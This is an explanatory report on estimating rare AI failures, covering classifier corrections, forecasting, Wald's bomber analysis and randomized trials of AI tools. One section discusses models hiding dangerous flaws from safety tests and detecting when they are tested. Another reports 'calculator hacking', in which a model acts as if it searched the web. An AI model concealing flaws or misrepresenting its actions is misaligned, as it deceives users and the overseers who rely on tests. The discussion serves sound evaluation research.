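Reviewers can find more of the missed cases by reading more of the records likely to contain them. Many classifiers give each conversation a risk score and flag those above a threshold. Suppose the 10,000 highest-scoring unflagged conversations contain eight of the ten missed cases. Reviewers who read a random half of those conversations would find about four cases. Each case had a one-in-two chance of being selected, so it counts as two, and the estimate for the group is about eight.

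The reviewers might also read 5,000 of the remaining 988,910 conversations. Each would have about a one-in-200 chance of selection, so a harmful one found there would count as nearly 200. The estimate would be right on average, but the reviewers would probably find no harmful conversations, which would make it slightly low. In the rare cases when they found one, it would be far too high.

Dobi and colleagues have used a version of this method at Pinterest every day for over a year to estimate what share of views goes to posts that break a given rule. Posts with more views and higher risk scores are more likely to enter the sample, but every post has some chance. A language model labels the sampled posts, and the researchers correct the estimate for each post's chance of selection. In three policy areas, the share of rule-breaking posts in the sample was 6 to 11 times higher when they used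 risk scores than when they sampled by views alone.

Relying too heavily on risk scores makes the estimate less precise. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, weighting by the score narrowed the confidence interval by about 46 percent. Weighting by the score's fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as weighting by the score itself did, because the few violations with low scores had so much influence on the estimate.

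The labeling model also makes mistakes, so Pinterest sends a random subsample to human reviewers. Pinterest applies the Rogan-Gladen correction when the false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate.

### Combining machine and human labels

Prediction-powered inference combines many machine labels with a few human ones. A model labels every record, people label a random sample, and the difference between the two sets of labels in that sample corrects the overall figure:

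estimate = average machine label in the full set + average of (human label − machine label) in the sample

Suppose a model finds an error in 12 percent of 100,000 conversations. In a random sample of 1,000, it finds errors in 11 percent and people find them in 8 percent. The model's rate is 3 points too high in the sample, so the estimate for the full set is 9 percent.

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), which introduced the method, also calculated confidence intervals without the correction, treating the machine labels as accurate. These intervals missed the true value in every application it tried. With the correction, the estimate is right on average even if the machine labels are biased (*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, 2026). When the machine labels are poor, analysts can give them less weight, or none, in which case the estimate rests entirely on the human sample.

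The gain in precision may be modest. If the model wrongly flagged 40 of the 1,000 sampled conversations and missed 10, the standard error would fall from 0.86 percentage points for the human labels alone to about 0.71. Adding roughly 470 more human labels would achieve the same reduction.

The basic method works poorly for very rare behavior when the sample is small. In the example with 100 harmful conversations per million, a random sample of 1,000 would contain one false flag on average and probably no harmful conversations. The estimate would then be 1,090 harmful conversations per million if the sample contained no false flags, 90 if it contained one, and negative if it contained two. *Active Statistical Inference* (2024) extends the method by choosing which records people should label, instead of drawing them all with equal probability.

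*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) sets out the different assumptions behind the two corrections. Prediction-powered inference requires the average difference between human and machine labels to be the same in the sample and the full set. If people label conversations in spring and harm becomes more common by autumn, the correction calculated in spring may be wrong. The Rogan-Gladen estimator remains valid if the classifier's sensitivity and specificity have not changed.

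That condition can easily fail when a developer compares two models. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, used AI judges to grade two models' answers to biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but one judge's uncorrected grades put Gemma 12.7 points behind. A Rogan-Gladen correction that used the same error rates for both models put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95 percent interval of 19 to 49 points. The judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's, so one set of error rates could not be right for both. Prediction-powered inference, with separate human labels for each model, put Gemma 14.9 points ahead, about three times the true difference.

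A developer who wants to know whether a new version behaves better should therefore check the classifier on answers from each version. Sometimes it is better to use human labels alone. Lee and colleagues tested seven AI judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. For a given number of human labels, using the labels directly gave a more precise estimate than using them to correct any of the judges. On another benchmark, where judging may have been easier, adding one AI judge improved on human labels alone.

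### Forecasting from small tests

Before release, there are no user conversations to review, and a test of a few thousand questions is unlikely to reveal a behavior that occurs once in a million. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict such behavior from tests in which it never appeared. They used the fact that a model's answers to the same question vary, so a question that gets a safe answer once may still have a small chance of getting a harmful one. The method has four steps.

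1. Estimate the probability of a harmful answer for each test question, either by sampling many answers or by calculating the probability of a particular one.
2. Take the ten questions with the highest probabilities, and convert each probability *p* to a score, −log(−log *p*).
3. Fit a straight line relating these scores to the logarithm of the share of questions that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to rarer questions, such as the worst one in 100,000.

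In one comparison, the researchers used 900 questions to forecast the highest probability among 90,000. For requests for dangerous chemical or biological information, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, compared with 72 percent across all settings in the main misuse test. The average error across all those settings was a factor of about 50, so the forecasts outside the factor-of-ten range must have been far off. Forecasts were too low, and therefore falsely reassuring, 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler statistical model.

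The method assumes that test questions and real questions come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues had a model write their questions and did not check forecasts for deployments more than a thousand times larger than the test. Users may also change what they ask once they learn what the model will do.

Tests can also miss a separate kind of failure entirely, and a line fitted to ordinary failures would not reveal it. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) gives a formula for the chance that a failure with frequency *ε* is absent from *m* tests but appears at least once in *N* uses, which is approximately e^(−*mε*) × (1 − e^(−*Nε*)). With a frequency of one in 100,000, a thousand tests and a million uses, the chance is 99 percent.

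Newer methods search for rare failures while keeping track of how unlikely they are. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) starts with random prompts, keeps those with the most severe results, generates variations on them and repeats. If each round keeps the worst tenth, three rounds reach behavior with a probability of one in a thousand. The method needed as few as 200 evaluations to estimate how often models produce extremely long answers. But the prompts come from a mathematical procedure, and the paper warns that the results are not estimates of rates in deployment. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to partly written answers, generating more continuations of those that seem likely to end in failure.

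OpenAI has tested forecasts of model misbehavior against rates measured after release. For *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real conversations with an earlier model, removed everything after a chosen user message and had the new model write the next reply. An AI grader then counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehavior in the simulated replies, and later in real ones. The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the measured rates, or roughly a hemibel, which was precise enough for a wartime analyst's first study.

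The forecasts were most useful when rates changed substantially. For GPT-5.4, they were more accurate than assuming no change in only 11 of the 20 categories, but in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had done a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the measured rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. The researchers attribute most of the error to differences between the simulation and the real product. They also note that a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million.

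Because the same grader measured both rates, a close match between them does not show that either is correct. Suppose the true rate was 2 per 100,000 before release and 35 per 100,000 after, and the grader also wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000. The measured rates would be about 12 and 45, so a forecast that was wrong by a factor of more than 17 would appear wrong by a factor of less than four.

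## Survivorship bias and other missing cases

Correcting a classifier's errors helps only with records that exist. Some cases are never recorded, and if they differ from the recorded ones, collecting more records of the same kind won't help. Survivorship bias is the error of drawing conclusions from the cases that came through a process without allowing for those that didn't. In the usual example, analysts can count the holes in bombers that return from a raid but not in the bombers that are lost, which have the worst damage.

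The mathematician Abraham Wald worked on this problem around 1943 at the Statistical Research Group, a wartime team of scientists at Columbia University. CNA published his eight memoranda as *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors* (Wald, 1980). They show how much an analyst can work out about the missing aircraft and what the analyst must know beforehand.

### The chance of surviving a hit

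Wald's method starts from the number of aircraft that took part in combat and the number that returned with no hits, one hit, two hits and so on. In the first example, 400 aircraft took part and 380 returned. Of these, 320 had no hits, 32 had one, 20 had two, 4 had three, 2 had four and 2 had five.

The returning aircraft had taken 102 hits in total, so looking at them alone would make hits seem harmless. To include the other 20 aircraft, Wald imagined that the enemy had fired dummy bullets, which leave a mark but do no damage. All 400 aircraft would then have returned, and 80 would have had marks, made up of the 60 that actually returned with hits and the 20 that did not return.

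Let *q* be the chance of surviving one hit. An aircraft that takes two hits has a chance of *q*² of returning, one that takes three has a chance of *q*³, and so on. Dividing the 20 aircraft that returned with two hits by *q*² therefore gives the number that took two hits in the imaginary raid. Adding up all the groups gives:

32/*q* + 20/*q*² + 4/*q*³ + 2/*q*⁴ + 2/*q*⁵ = 80

The only value of *q* between 0 and 1 that satisfies this equation is about 0.851. Each hit therefore had about a 15 percent chance of bringing the aircraft down. By the same estimate, about 12 of the missing aircraft went down at the first hit, five at the second and three at later ones.

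In its general form, the equation allows each hit to have a different chance of survival:

*a*₁/*q*₁ + *a*₂/(*q*₁*q*₂) + … + *a*ₙ/(*q*₁*q*₂…*q*ₙ) = 1 − *a*₀

Here *a*ᵢ is the share of all aircraft that returned with *i* hits, and *q*ᵢ is the chance of surviving the *i*th hit after surviving the earlier ones. One equation cannot determine several unknown chances, so the answer of 0.851 depends on assuming they are all equal.

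Damage from earlier hits might well make the next one more dangerous. In another example, 13 percent of aircraft returned with hits and 9 percent did not return. If every hit were equally dangerous, the chance of surviving five hits would be about 25 percent. Wald instead assumed that the chance of surviving each hit was between 80 and 90 percent of the chance of surviving the one before, which lowered the estimate to between 9 and 15 percent.

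Casselman points out a further assumption in *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, that enemy fire caused all the losses. If five of the 20 missing aircraft in the first example had run out of fuel without taking a hit, *q*, the chance of surviving a hit, would rise from 0.85 to 0.88. Small samples add uncertainty. With 500 aircraft, of which 25 did not return, Wald calculated a 95 percent confidence interval for *q* of 0.801 to 0.912, so the risk of loss from each hit could be from about 9 to 20 percent.

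### Where the hits fell

Wald extended the method to find which parts of an aircraft were most vulnerable. In his example, 359 of 400 aircraft returned: 240 with no hits, 68 with one, 29 with two, 12 with three and 10 with four. The equation gives an overall survival chance of 0.85 per hit. Wald then assumed that enemy fire struck each part in proportion to its surface area. If all parts had been equally vulnerable, the 202 hits on the returning aircraft would also have been spread in proportion to surface area.

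| Part | Share of surface area | Hits expected | Hits found | Chance of surviving a hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engines | 27% | 54 | 39 | 0.61 |
| Fuselage | 35% | 70 | 78 | 0.95 |
| Fuel system | 15% | 31 | 31 | 0.85 |
| Other parts | 23% | 47 | 54 | 0.98 |

To get the last column, Wald divided the hits found by the hits expected and multiplied by 0.85. The engines had 15 fewer hits than expected because many aircraft with engine hits had not returned. On these figures, engine hits caused about 70 percent of the losses.

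The useful clue for placing armor is a shortage of holes in the returning aircraft compared with the number expected in each part. People often summarize the lesson as "put armor where the returning aircraft have the fewest holes", but in Wald's own example that rule would protect the wrong part. The fuel system had the fewest holes, but a hit on the engines was more than twice as likely to bring the aircraft down.

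The expected number has to come from somewhere other than the damage to returning aircraft, as Wald proved with a simple case. An aircraft has two parts, and all the hits on returning aircraft are on the first part. Either the enemy never hits the second part, and armor there would be useless, or every hit there is fatal, and armor would be essential. The returning aircraft would look the same either way, so examining more of them would not help.

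Wald thought analysts could use the spread of the enemy's gunfire to calculate where hits would fall, or fire dummy bullets at an aircraft and record where they struck. Neither method was perfect, because each part's exposed area depends on the angle of the enemy's attack, which can change during combat.

Without this information, analysts can still do a worst-case calculation by assuming that hits to one part caused every loss. In the example, 41 aircraft did not return. If fuselage hits had caused all 41 losses, and the 78 fuselage hits had been on 78 different aircraft, 78 of the 119 aircraft hit there would have returned. The chance of surviving a fuselage hit would therefore be at least 66 percent. This is well below the 95 percent in the table, but it still shows that fuselage hits were not usually fatal.

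A part known to be invulnerable can also help. If a type of gun puts 20 percent of its hits on such a part, then 20 of every 100 hits are on that part, and the aircraft survives all of them. If the part has 25 percent of the gun's hits on returning aircraft, those 20 hits are a quarter of the hits that aircraft survived. Aircraft therefore survived 80 of the 100 hits, and one hit in five was fatal. Wald used this idea to study how dangerous different enemy guns were when nobody knew how often the enemy used each one.

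### The record and the legend

In the popular story, the American military plans to armor its bombers where they have the most holes, until Wald tells it to armor the engines instead. Casselman found very little evidence for the best parts of this story. The memoranda contain no advice about armor. A memoir by Wald's colleague, the statistician W. Allen Wallis, mentions the group's work on aircraft vulnerability twice without naming Wald. As Casselman understands it, the group generally answered the questions it received and left the military to decide what to do.

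Casselman later added a postscript that restores some of the story. In a reply to comments on the memoir, Wallis had written that the military was inclined to protect the parts that showed the most hits on returning aircraft. Wallis also credited Wald with seeing that vulnerable parts would show fewer hits, and with having good evidence that hits fell evenly over the aircraft. Wallis is therefore a witness to both the military's mistake and Wald's correction, though he was writing nearly four decades later. His remarks do not show that anyone moved any armor. Token Wisdom's *The Bullet Holes We Can't See*, an opinion post about AI, asserts that Wald's insight "saved thousands of lives", but neither the memoranda nor Wallis's remarks support this.

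The group's surviving papers are an incomplete sample. Wallis found a box of them when moving house and gave it to Phil DePoy of CNA, who kept the Wald memoranda and judged most of the rest not worth preserving. The memoranda contain no advice about armor, but given how they survived, that is only weak evidence that Wald never gave any.

### Evidence from other aircraft

British analysts also had to find substitutes for the bombers they could not examine. According to the Air Ministry history, Bomber Command's operational research section wanted to know how often fire destroyed bombers over enemy territory. In September 1942 it looked at German aircraft brought down over Britain, where wrecks and witnesses were available. About 25 percent had fallen in flames, and the section suggested that the proportion for British losses was similar. The estimate assumed that German aircraft under British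 fire burned about as easily as British aircraft under German fire.

The section believed that many fires started with an explosion of fuel vapor inside a partly empty tank. To test this, the Royal Aircraft Establishment fired one incendiary round into each of two quarter-full tanks, and both exploded. In April 1943 Bomber Command demanded equipment to fill the empty space in its tanks with nitrogen, which does not burn. The first aircraft with the equipment did not fly on operations until a year later, and defects prevented much further progress before the war ended.

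Analysts also tried to work out where hits fell. A study of aircraft damaged by antiaircraft fire found twice as many strikes from below as from above, which helped them calculate how many strikes to expect on each part. But if the damaged aircraft were ones that had returned, and strikes from above were more often fatal, survivorship bias would distort this ratio. In *Vulnerability of bombers to H.A.A. fire, October 1944* (1944), the operational research sections of Bomber Command and the US Eighth and Ninth Air Forces counted how many bombers had one, two, three or more holes from antiaircraft shells. Wald's equation requires such counts and the number of aircraft lost to those shells.

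In an earlier comparison of gun turrets, the section found damage to the electrical part of one turret system on returning aircraft in only one case in 450 sorties. That system may have been hard to damage, or bombers that lost the use of it may have been unable to defend themselves and failed to return. The section's comparison of liquid-cooled and air-cooled engines was less open to this doubt because it used the share of each type of aircraft that went missing, although the aircraft types could still have differed in ways other than their engines.

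### Claims that nobody could check

Sometimes the record of a case exists but the information needed to correct it is missing. Blackett came across this problem when working on antiaircraft guns, which seemed more accurate on the coast than inland. When an inland battery claimed to have shot down an aircraft, searchers could look for the wreckage and correct the claim if they found none. Aircraft that fell into the sea left no wreckage to find, so the coastal guns' mistaken claims stayed in the totals. If a coastal and an inland battery each claimed 20 aircraft but shot down only ten, the coastal battery would appear twice as good.

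Archaeologists can now check some wartime claims at sea against the wrecks. McCartney's *The Archaeology of Second World War U-boat Losses in the English Channel* compares the remains of 33 U-boats sunk between June 1944 and May 1945 with the Admiralty's 1946 assessments. The assessments were 57 percent accurate, up from 48 percent in the First World War. Accuracy was closely related to the availability of detailed signals intelligence, which gave the assessors evidence other than the attacker's report.

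Unequal checking can distort figures for AI systems too. Programmers soon notice if a program crashes, but a reader may never notice a wrong date in a summary of a historical document. If a company relies on users to report errors, its model may look better at history than at programming only because errors in history are harder to spot.

### What AI records leave out

Wald's method has no standard equivalent for AI systems, but the same reasoning applies by analogy. For each kind of missing case, the analyst needs outside information, just as Wald needed a known distribution of hits.

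People who give up on a chatbot stop rating it and do not appear in surveys of its current users. Suppose 1,000 people try a chatbot, 400 stop using it within three months, and 90 percent of the remaining 600 are satisfied. The satisfied share of all 1,000 could be anywhere from 54 percent, if none of the 400 were satisfied, to 94 percent, if all of them were. Surveying a random sample of the people who left would narrow this range. If 30 percent of those who left had been satisfied, the overall figure would be 66 percent. Researchers should follow up carefully with people who do not reply at first, since they may have disliked the product most or may hardly remember it.

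A company has an advantage over Bomber Command because it may still have the conversations of users who left, and can look for failures shortly before they stopped using the system. It could treat failures as hits and departures as losses. But users also leave because the price goes up or they have finished a project, just as some aircraft crash for mechanical reasons. The departure rate among users who experienced no failures gives a rough idea of how many would have left anyway.

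Tasks that people never give to an AI system are harder to study, because they don't appear in its logs. Programmers, for example, may give an agent only the tasks they expect it to complete. Many software teams already keep a list of all their work, whoever did it, and the missing tasks are on that list. If the list has 500 tasks and the agent completed 160 of the 200 it received, its success rate was 80 percent. The team could have the agent attempt a random 50 of the other 300 tasks on a copy of the code. If it completed 15, or 30 percent, its estimated success rate on all 500 would be 50 percent.

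The 80 percent rate measures the agent's performance on the work that programmers now give it, but the 50 percent rate is a better guide for a manager considering giving it all the work. Experiments can lose tasks for the opposite reason, when developers decline to do certain work without AI.

Filters also create missing cases, because when a filter stops a conversation before the model answers, the analyst cannot see what the answer would have been. The log then makes the model look safer than it would be without the filter, and it does not show how many of the stopped requests were harmless. To find out, the company can send the stopped requests to the model in a closed system, where no user sees the answers. This is probably the closest equivalent to Wald's dummy bullets.

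For example, a filter might stop 200 of 10,000 conversations, and the model might give ten harmful answers in the remaining 9,800. If the company then gives the 200 blocked requests to the model and gets 80 harmful answers, the model would have given about 90 harmful answers without the filter. The other 120 requests would have received harmless answers, so the filter may have turned away many people unnecessarily. The estimate is rough because it covers only the next answer in each blocked conversation, not the rest of the conversation. For low-risk requests, the company could instead have the filter record its decisions for a while without stopping anything.

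When a user accepts a wrong answer, the log looks the same as it would for a success. To estimate how many failures users miss, a company needs a check that does not depend on users, such as having experts examine a random sample of answers that drew no complaint. It can also plant errors to estimate how many mistakes reviewers miss. Suppose it secretly inserts 50 mistakes into a set of AI-written reports. If reviewers find 20 of them, they are catching about 40 percent. If they also find 80 genuine mistakes, the reports probably contained about 200 of them.

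This method works because the company knows how many mistakes it planted. The method also assumes that genuine mistakes are as easy to find as planted ones, which may be too optimistic when a model's mistakes are fluent and plausible. Even people who notice a failure may not report it.

### Models that developers withhold

Token Wisdom applies the story of the bombers to AI models. It argues that developers delete models that behave dangerously in testing, so studies of deployed models include only the survivors. Those models may seem safe because they are, or because they have learned to hide behavior that would have got them deleted. The post gives no examples of this happening, and its argument combines two separate problems.

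Cases can go missing when developers select which models to release. Imagine that a developer trains 20 models, five of which have a dangerous flaw, and that its tests catch four of those five. The developer releases the other 16, so one in 16 released models has the flaw, compared with one in four of all the models trained. The lower rate is the right one for judging how risky the released models are, because the tests have made them safer as a group. But someone who used it to predict how often the next model will have the flaw before testing would underestimate the risk.

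The other problem is concealment. Researchers can still study a released model with a hidden flaw, so the case is not missing, but their tests do not reveal the flaw. This is more like a wrong answer that a user accepts. Selection makes the problem harder, because the flawed models that are released are the ones the tests are bad at catching. Running the same tests again after release would probably not reveal their flaws.

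An analyst cannot tell how many flawed models pass the tests just from the number that fail. If the tests catch 80 percent of flawed models, four failures suggest that there were five flawed models and that the developer released one. If the tests catch only 40 percent, the same four failures suggest that there were ten and that the developer released six. As with Wald's two-part aircraft, the analyst needs outside information to choose between these explanations. Here, that information is the share of flawed models that the tests catch.

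Researchers could train a model to hide a known flaw, keep it in a closed laboratory, and ask testers who do not know what the flaw is to look for it. Repeating this with different flaws would give an estimate of how many the tests catch. Token Wisdom argues that nobody can safely find this out because it would mean deploying a deceptive model to see whether it escapes detection, but this experiment would not require deployment. As with planted errors, the estimate would be too high if flaws that arise during ordinary training were harder to find.

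The post also objects that developers have deleted the models that failed. If so, they could start keeping copies of the models they decide not to release, along with the test results, whereas Bomber Command could not recover aircraft that came down in Germany.

The suggestion that deleting one model teaches others to hide is the least convincing part of the post. A model cannot learn from another model's deletion unless information about the deletion enters its training. But something similar could happen in the training of a single model. If developers penalize bad behavior only when they detect it, a model can avoid the penalty by behaving well or by hiding the behavior. Some models can already detect when they are being tested, so developers have good reason to look for concealment.

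Records of real use can reveal some of what the tests miss, such as how often OpenAI's model engaged in "calculator hacking". That behavior was common and visible enough for a grader to find in ordinary conversations. The logs might not reveal a flaw either if it appeared only in very unusual circumstances, or if the model could also hide it from the grader.

Survivorship bias is therefore most convincing as a reason not to generalize from deployed models. Their good behavior is weak evidence about models that developers have withheld, or about new ones that they have not yet tested. Survivorship bias does not show that many deployed models are secretly dangerous. To estimate how many are, outsiders would need to know how many models failed safety tests and how often those tests catch a known flaw. The number of withheld models would be a poor substitute for the number that failed, because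 a developer may also withhold a model that is too expensive to run.

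## Experiments on AI in live use

When records leave out the cases an analyst needs, an experiment can sometimes supply them. For example, a company can toss a coin to decide whether each task goes to an AI system, rather than letting programmers choose, and compare the results. Wartime analysts also ran experiments when they could not answer a question from combat records.

### Wartime trials with ordinary crews

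Morse and Kimball devoted a chapter to planned "operational experiments". They considered combat the only sure test of a weapon, but wrote that the enemy seldom let analysts hold conditions constant or vary them one at a time. Analysts might therefore learn from combat records that a tactic was failing, but not which part of it was at fault.

When bombs miss, the crew may have aimed badly, or the bombs may have scattered after release. To separate these causes by experiment, Morse and Kimball recommended dropping at least two bombs at a time. The gap between the two reflects only scatter, while their midpoint mainly reflects aim. In their example of 20 pairs, the standard deviation (a measure of the typical error) works out at about 25 feet for scatter and 160 feet for aim, so more consistent bombs would hardly have improved accuracy.

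Morse and Kimball insisted on testing with average crews working under their usual orders. A gun crew in a test could know no more about the approaching aircraft than it would in combat, and the scientists had to observe without interfering. Having one pilot fire several hundred rockets on a land range would not show how well a new rocket sight worked, because landmarks would help the pilot correct the aim. Morse and Kimball wanted several squadrons to fire at a towed target at sea, from different directions and on different days. They also advised letting some equipment deteriorate in the hands of the people who would maintain it in the fleet. Testing a new AI tool only on the company engineers who built it is the same mistake as relying on the single pilot.

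Morse and Kimball did not think such trials could replace combat records, because nobody could be sure how the enemy would act or how crews would react in battle. AI companies are better placed because they can run experiments on customers doing real work.

### What random assignment adds

Morse and Kimball handled differences between crews by measuring the effect of training. Random assignment also deals with differences that nobody has measured. In the study of guns on merchant ships, the ships that held their fire may have been easier to sink because aircraft had surprised them. If the British had assigned guns to ships by lot, and then compared all the ships with guns to all those without, surprise would have been about equally common in both groups, as would bad weather, inexperienced captains and anything else that did not depend on the guns.

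This kind of comparison includes the armed ships that never fired, and statisticians call it an intention-to-treat analysis. For an AI system, it measures the effect of giving people access, whether or not they use it.

Random assignment can still produce unequal groups by chance, especially if the groups are small, and a confidence interval shows how much this could affect the result. It also does not ensure that the people in an experiment resemble everyone else who will use the system.

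### Programmers with and without AI

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomized experiment by METR on whether AI made experienced programmers faster. Sixteen developers worked on 246 real tasks in large open-source projects, which they had contributed to for an average of five years. They described each task and estimated how long it would take, and then a simulated coin toss determined whether they could use AI for it. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

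Tasks took 19 percent longer when the developers could use AI. They had expected AI to reduce the time by 24 percent, and afterward they still believed it had saved them 20 percent. Although they misjudged AI's effect, they predicted fairly well which tasks would take longer, with a correlation of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times.

The raw averages showed a larger slowdown, of 34 percent. The researchers corrected for the fact that the tasks assigned to AI happened to be slightly harder, judging by the forecasts made before the coin toss. The developers timed themselves and knew when they were using AI, but if their optimism affected their timekeeping, it would probably have hidden a slowdown rather than created one.

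With AI, the developers wrote 47 percent more lines of code per hour of forecast work, so the same experiment could have shown a large benefit if productivity had been measured in lines of code.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. For example, the developers knew their projects very well, and they accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions. The sample was too small to establish how much each cause contributed. A Google trial reported in *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) estimated that AI made 96 engineers about 21 percent faster on a set task, though with a wide confidence interval. The slowdown may therefore have been specific to people working on large projects they already knew.

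METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. By then many developers did not want to work without AI, and METR had cut pay from $150 an hour to $50. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) concluded that the results did not reliably measure the effect of AI. The table compares the results of the two trials.

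| Trial | Developers | Change in time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, original developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Between 30 and 50 percent of the developers told METR that they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer completed none of the tasks they were assigned to do without AI. Others worked on something else while an agent was running, which made it hard to measure how long a task had taken.

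An experiment can miss most of the time AI saves if developers hold back the tasks where it helps most. Suppose a developer has 100 tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI saves 5 percent of the time on 70 of them and 60 percent on the other 30. If the developer submits only the 70, the experiment will show a 5 percent saving, but the saving on all 100 is about 22 percent. Randomly assigning tasks to be done with or without AI makes the comparison fair only for the tasks that enter the experiment.

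METR thought the true benefit was probably larger than its estimates, and that developers were gaining more from AI in early 2026 than a year before. Later evidence supports this. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times, and found that both assistants and agents raised coding productivity. In November, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) described a pilot in which no one had to work without AI. METR randomly assigned each participant one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, and gave everyone eight hours of working time to speed up a program that trains a model further. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match the eight-hour results of those with Opus 4.6, a speedup of 1.8 times.

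The pilot covered a single task and could not show how much faster developers worked with either model than without AI. But its results make the slowdown of early 2025 a poor guide to current models, which are several generations newer than those in that trial. It remains uncertain how much time current models save experienced developers across all their work, and METR's difficulties suggest that a trial with a group working without AI would be hard to run now.

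### A second opinion for clinicians in Kenya

Penda Health runs a network of clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of medical training and a supervised internship. Penda built AI Consult, which uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check a clinician's notes during each visit, but the clinician makes every decision. The tool shows a green mark if it detects no problem, a yellow one for a moderate concern, and a red alert that the clinician must acknowledge.

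Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied 39,849 visits to 15 clinics between January and April 2025. Penda randomly gave about half of the clinicians at each clinic access to the tool. For the others, it ran in "shadow mode", recording alerts without showing them. A panel of 108 physicians used the notes to rate a random sample of 5,666 visits, without knowing which clinicians had used the tool.

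At first the tool seemed to make little difference to what clinicians did. In both groups, 35 to 40 percent of visits ended with an unresolved red alert, counting those that shadow mode recorded but did not show to clinicians without the tool. Penda found that the system was often too slow and that clinicians were ignoring good advice. It made the tool faster, coached clinicians and showed them how they compared with their colleagues. The share of visits with an unresolved alert then fell to 20 percent among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40 percent among the others. Penda had followed most of the wartime cycle, and shadow mode gave it a baseline that Coastal Command never had.

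The table shows how much less common errors were among clinicians with the tool, with 95 percent confidence intervals in brackets.

| Type of error | First month | Main period, with coaching |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 17% (5 to 27) | 32% (22 to 41) |
| Ordering tests | 14% (3 to 24) | 10% (1 to 19) |
| Diagnosis | 6% (−6 to 17) | 16% (7 to 24) |
| Treatment | 4% (−3 to 11) | 13% (7 to 18) |

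The second column measures the effect of the tool and the coaching together, so another clinic that installed only the software might see less benefit. Coaching probably contributed to the improvement over the first month, but the intervals overlap and the result for tests moved slightly in the opposite direction. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis, but random assignment and blind ratings limit how much this could have influenced the results.

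A bigger doubt is whether better notes meant healthier patients. When Penda called patients eight days later, 3.8 percent of those whose clinicians had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 percent of the others. Chance could easily explain this difference, and only about 39 percent of patients answered.

A second trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), therefore measured treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts. It randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2 percent) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0 percent) without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with the tool, but the 95 percent interval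 ran from 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher.

NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* reported the adjusted result as a 23 percent decrease in treatment failures. The unadjusted failure rate was slightly higher with the tool. Some adjustment was reasonable because the groups were spread unevenly across clinics; one clinic, for example, contributed 1,088 patients with the tool and 401 without it. But a result that changes direction after adjustment is weak evidence of a benefit.

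The tool did improve the notes again. Experts who reviewed 2,000 visits were more likely to find the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when clinicians had used it. The two trials may differ on the tool's value mainly because they measured different things. Judging by the first trial's figures, physicians found treatment errors in about 57 percent of visits without the tool and 49 percent with it. In the second trial, only about 2 percent of patients had a treatment failure. So most of the errors in the notes probably made no difference to the patient within two weeks.

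The second trial also offered no incentives to follow the tool's advice. It began four days after the first ended, so some clinicians in the group without the tool may have used it earlier and remembered what they had learned. Either the lack of incentives or this earlier use could have made the tool's effect look smaller.

### Breast cancer screening in Sweden

A Swedish trial of about 106,000 women was large enough to measure the effect of AI on a rarer event, interval cancer. Gommers and colleagues (2026) reported the results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* The trial randomly assigned women to have their breast scans read by radiologists with AI support or by two radiologists without it. The AI sorted scans by risk so that a single radiologist could read most of them.

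Screening with AI detected 80.5 percent of cancers, compared with 73.8 percent without it, and caused no more false alarms. The share of cancers missed was 19.5 percent with AI and 26.2 percent without it, a difference of a factor of 1.3. That is far less than the hemibel, a factor of about 3, that wartime analysts looked for. A comparison of hospitals that had chosen to adopt AI with hospitals that had not could easily have missed it. Earlier results from the trial also showed a 44 percent cut in the radiologists' reading workload, according to a January 2026 report by ecancer.

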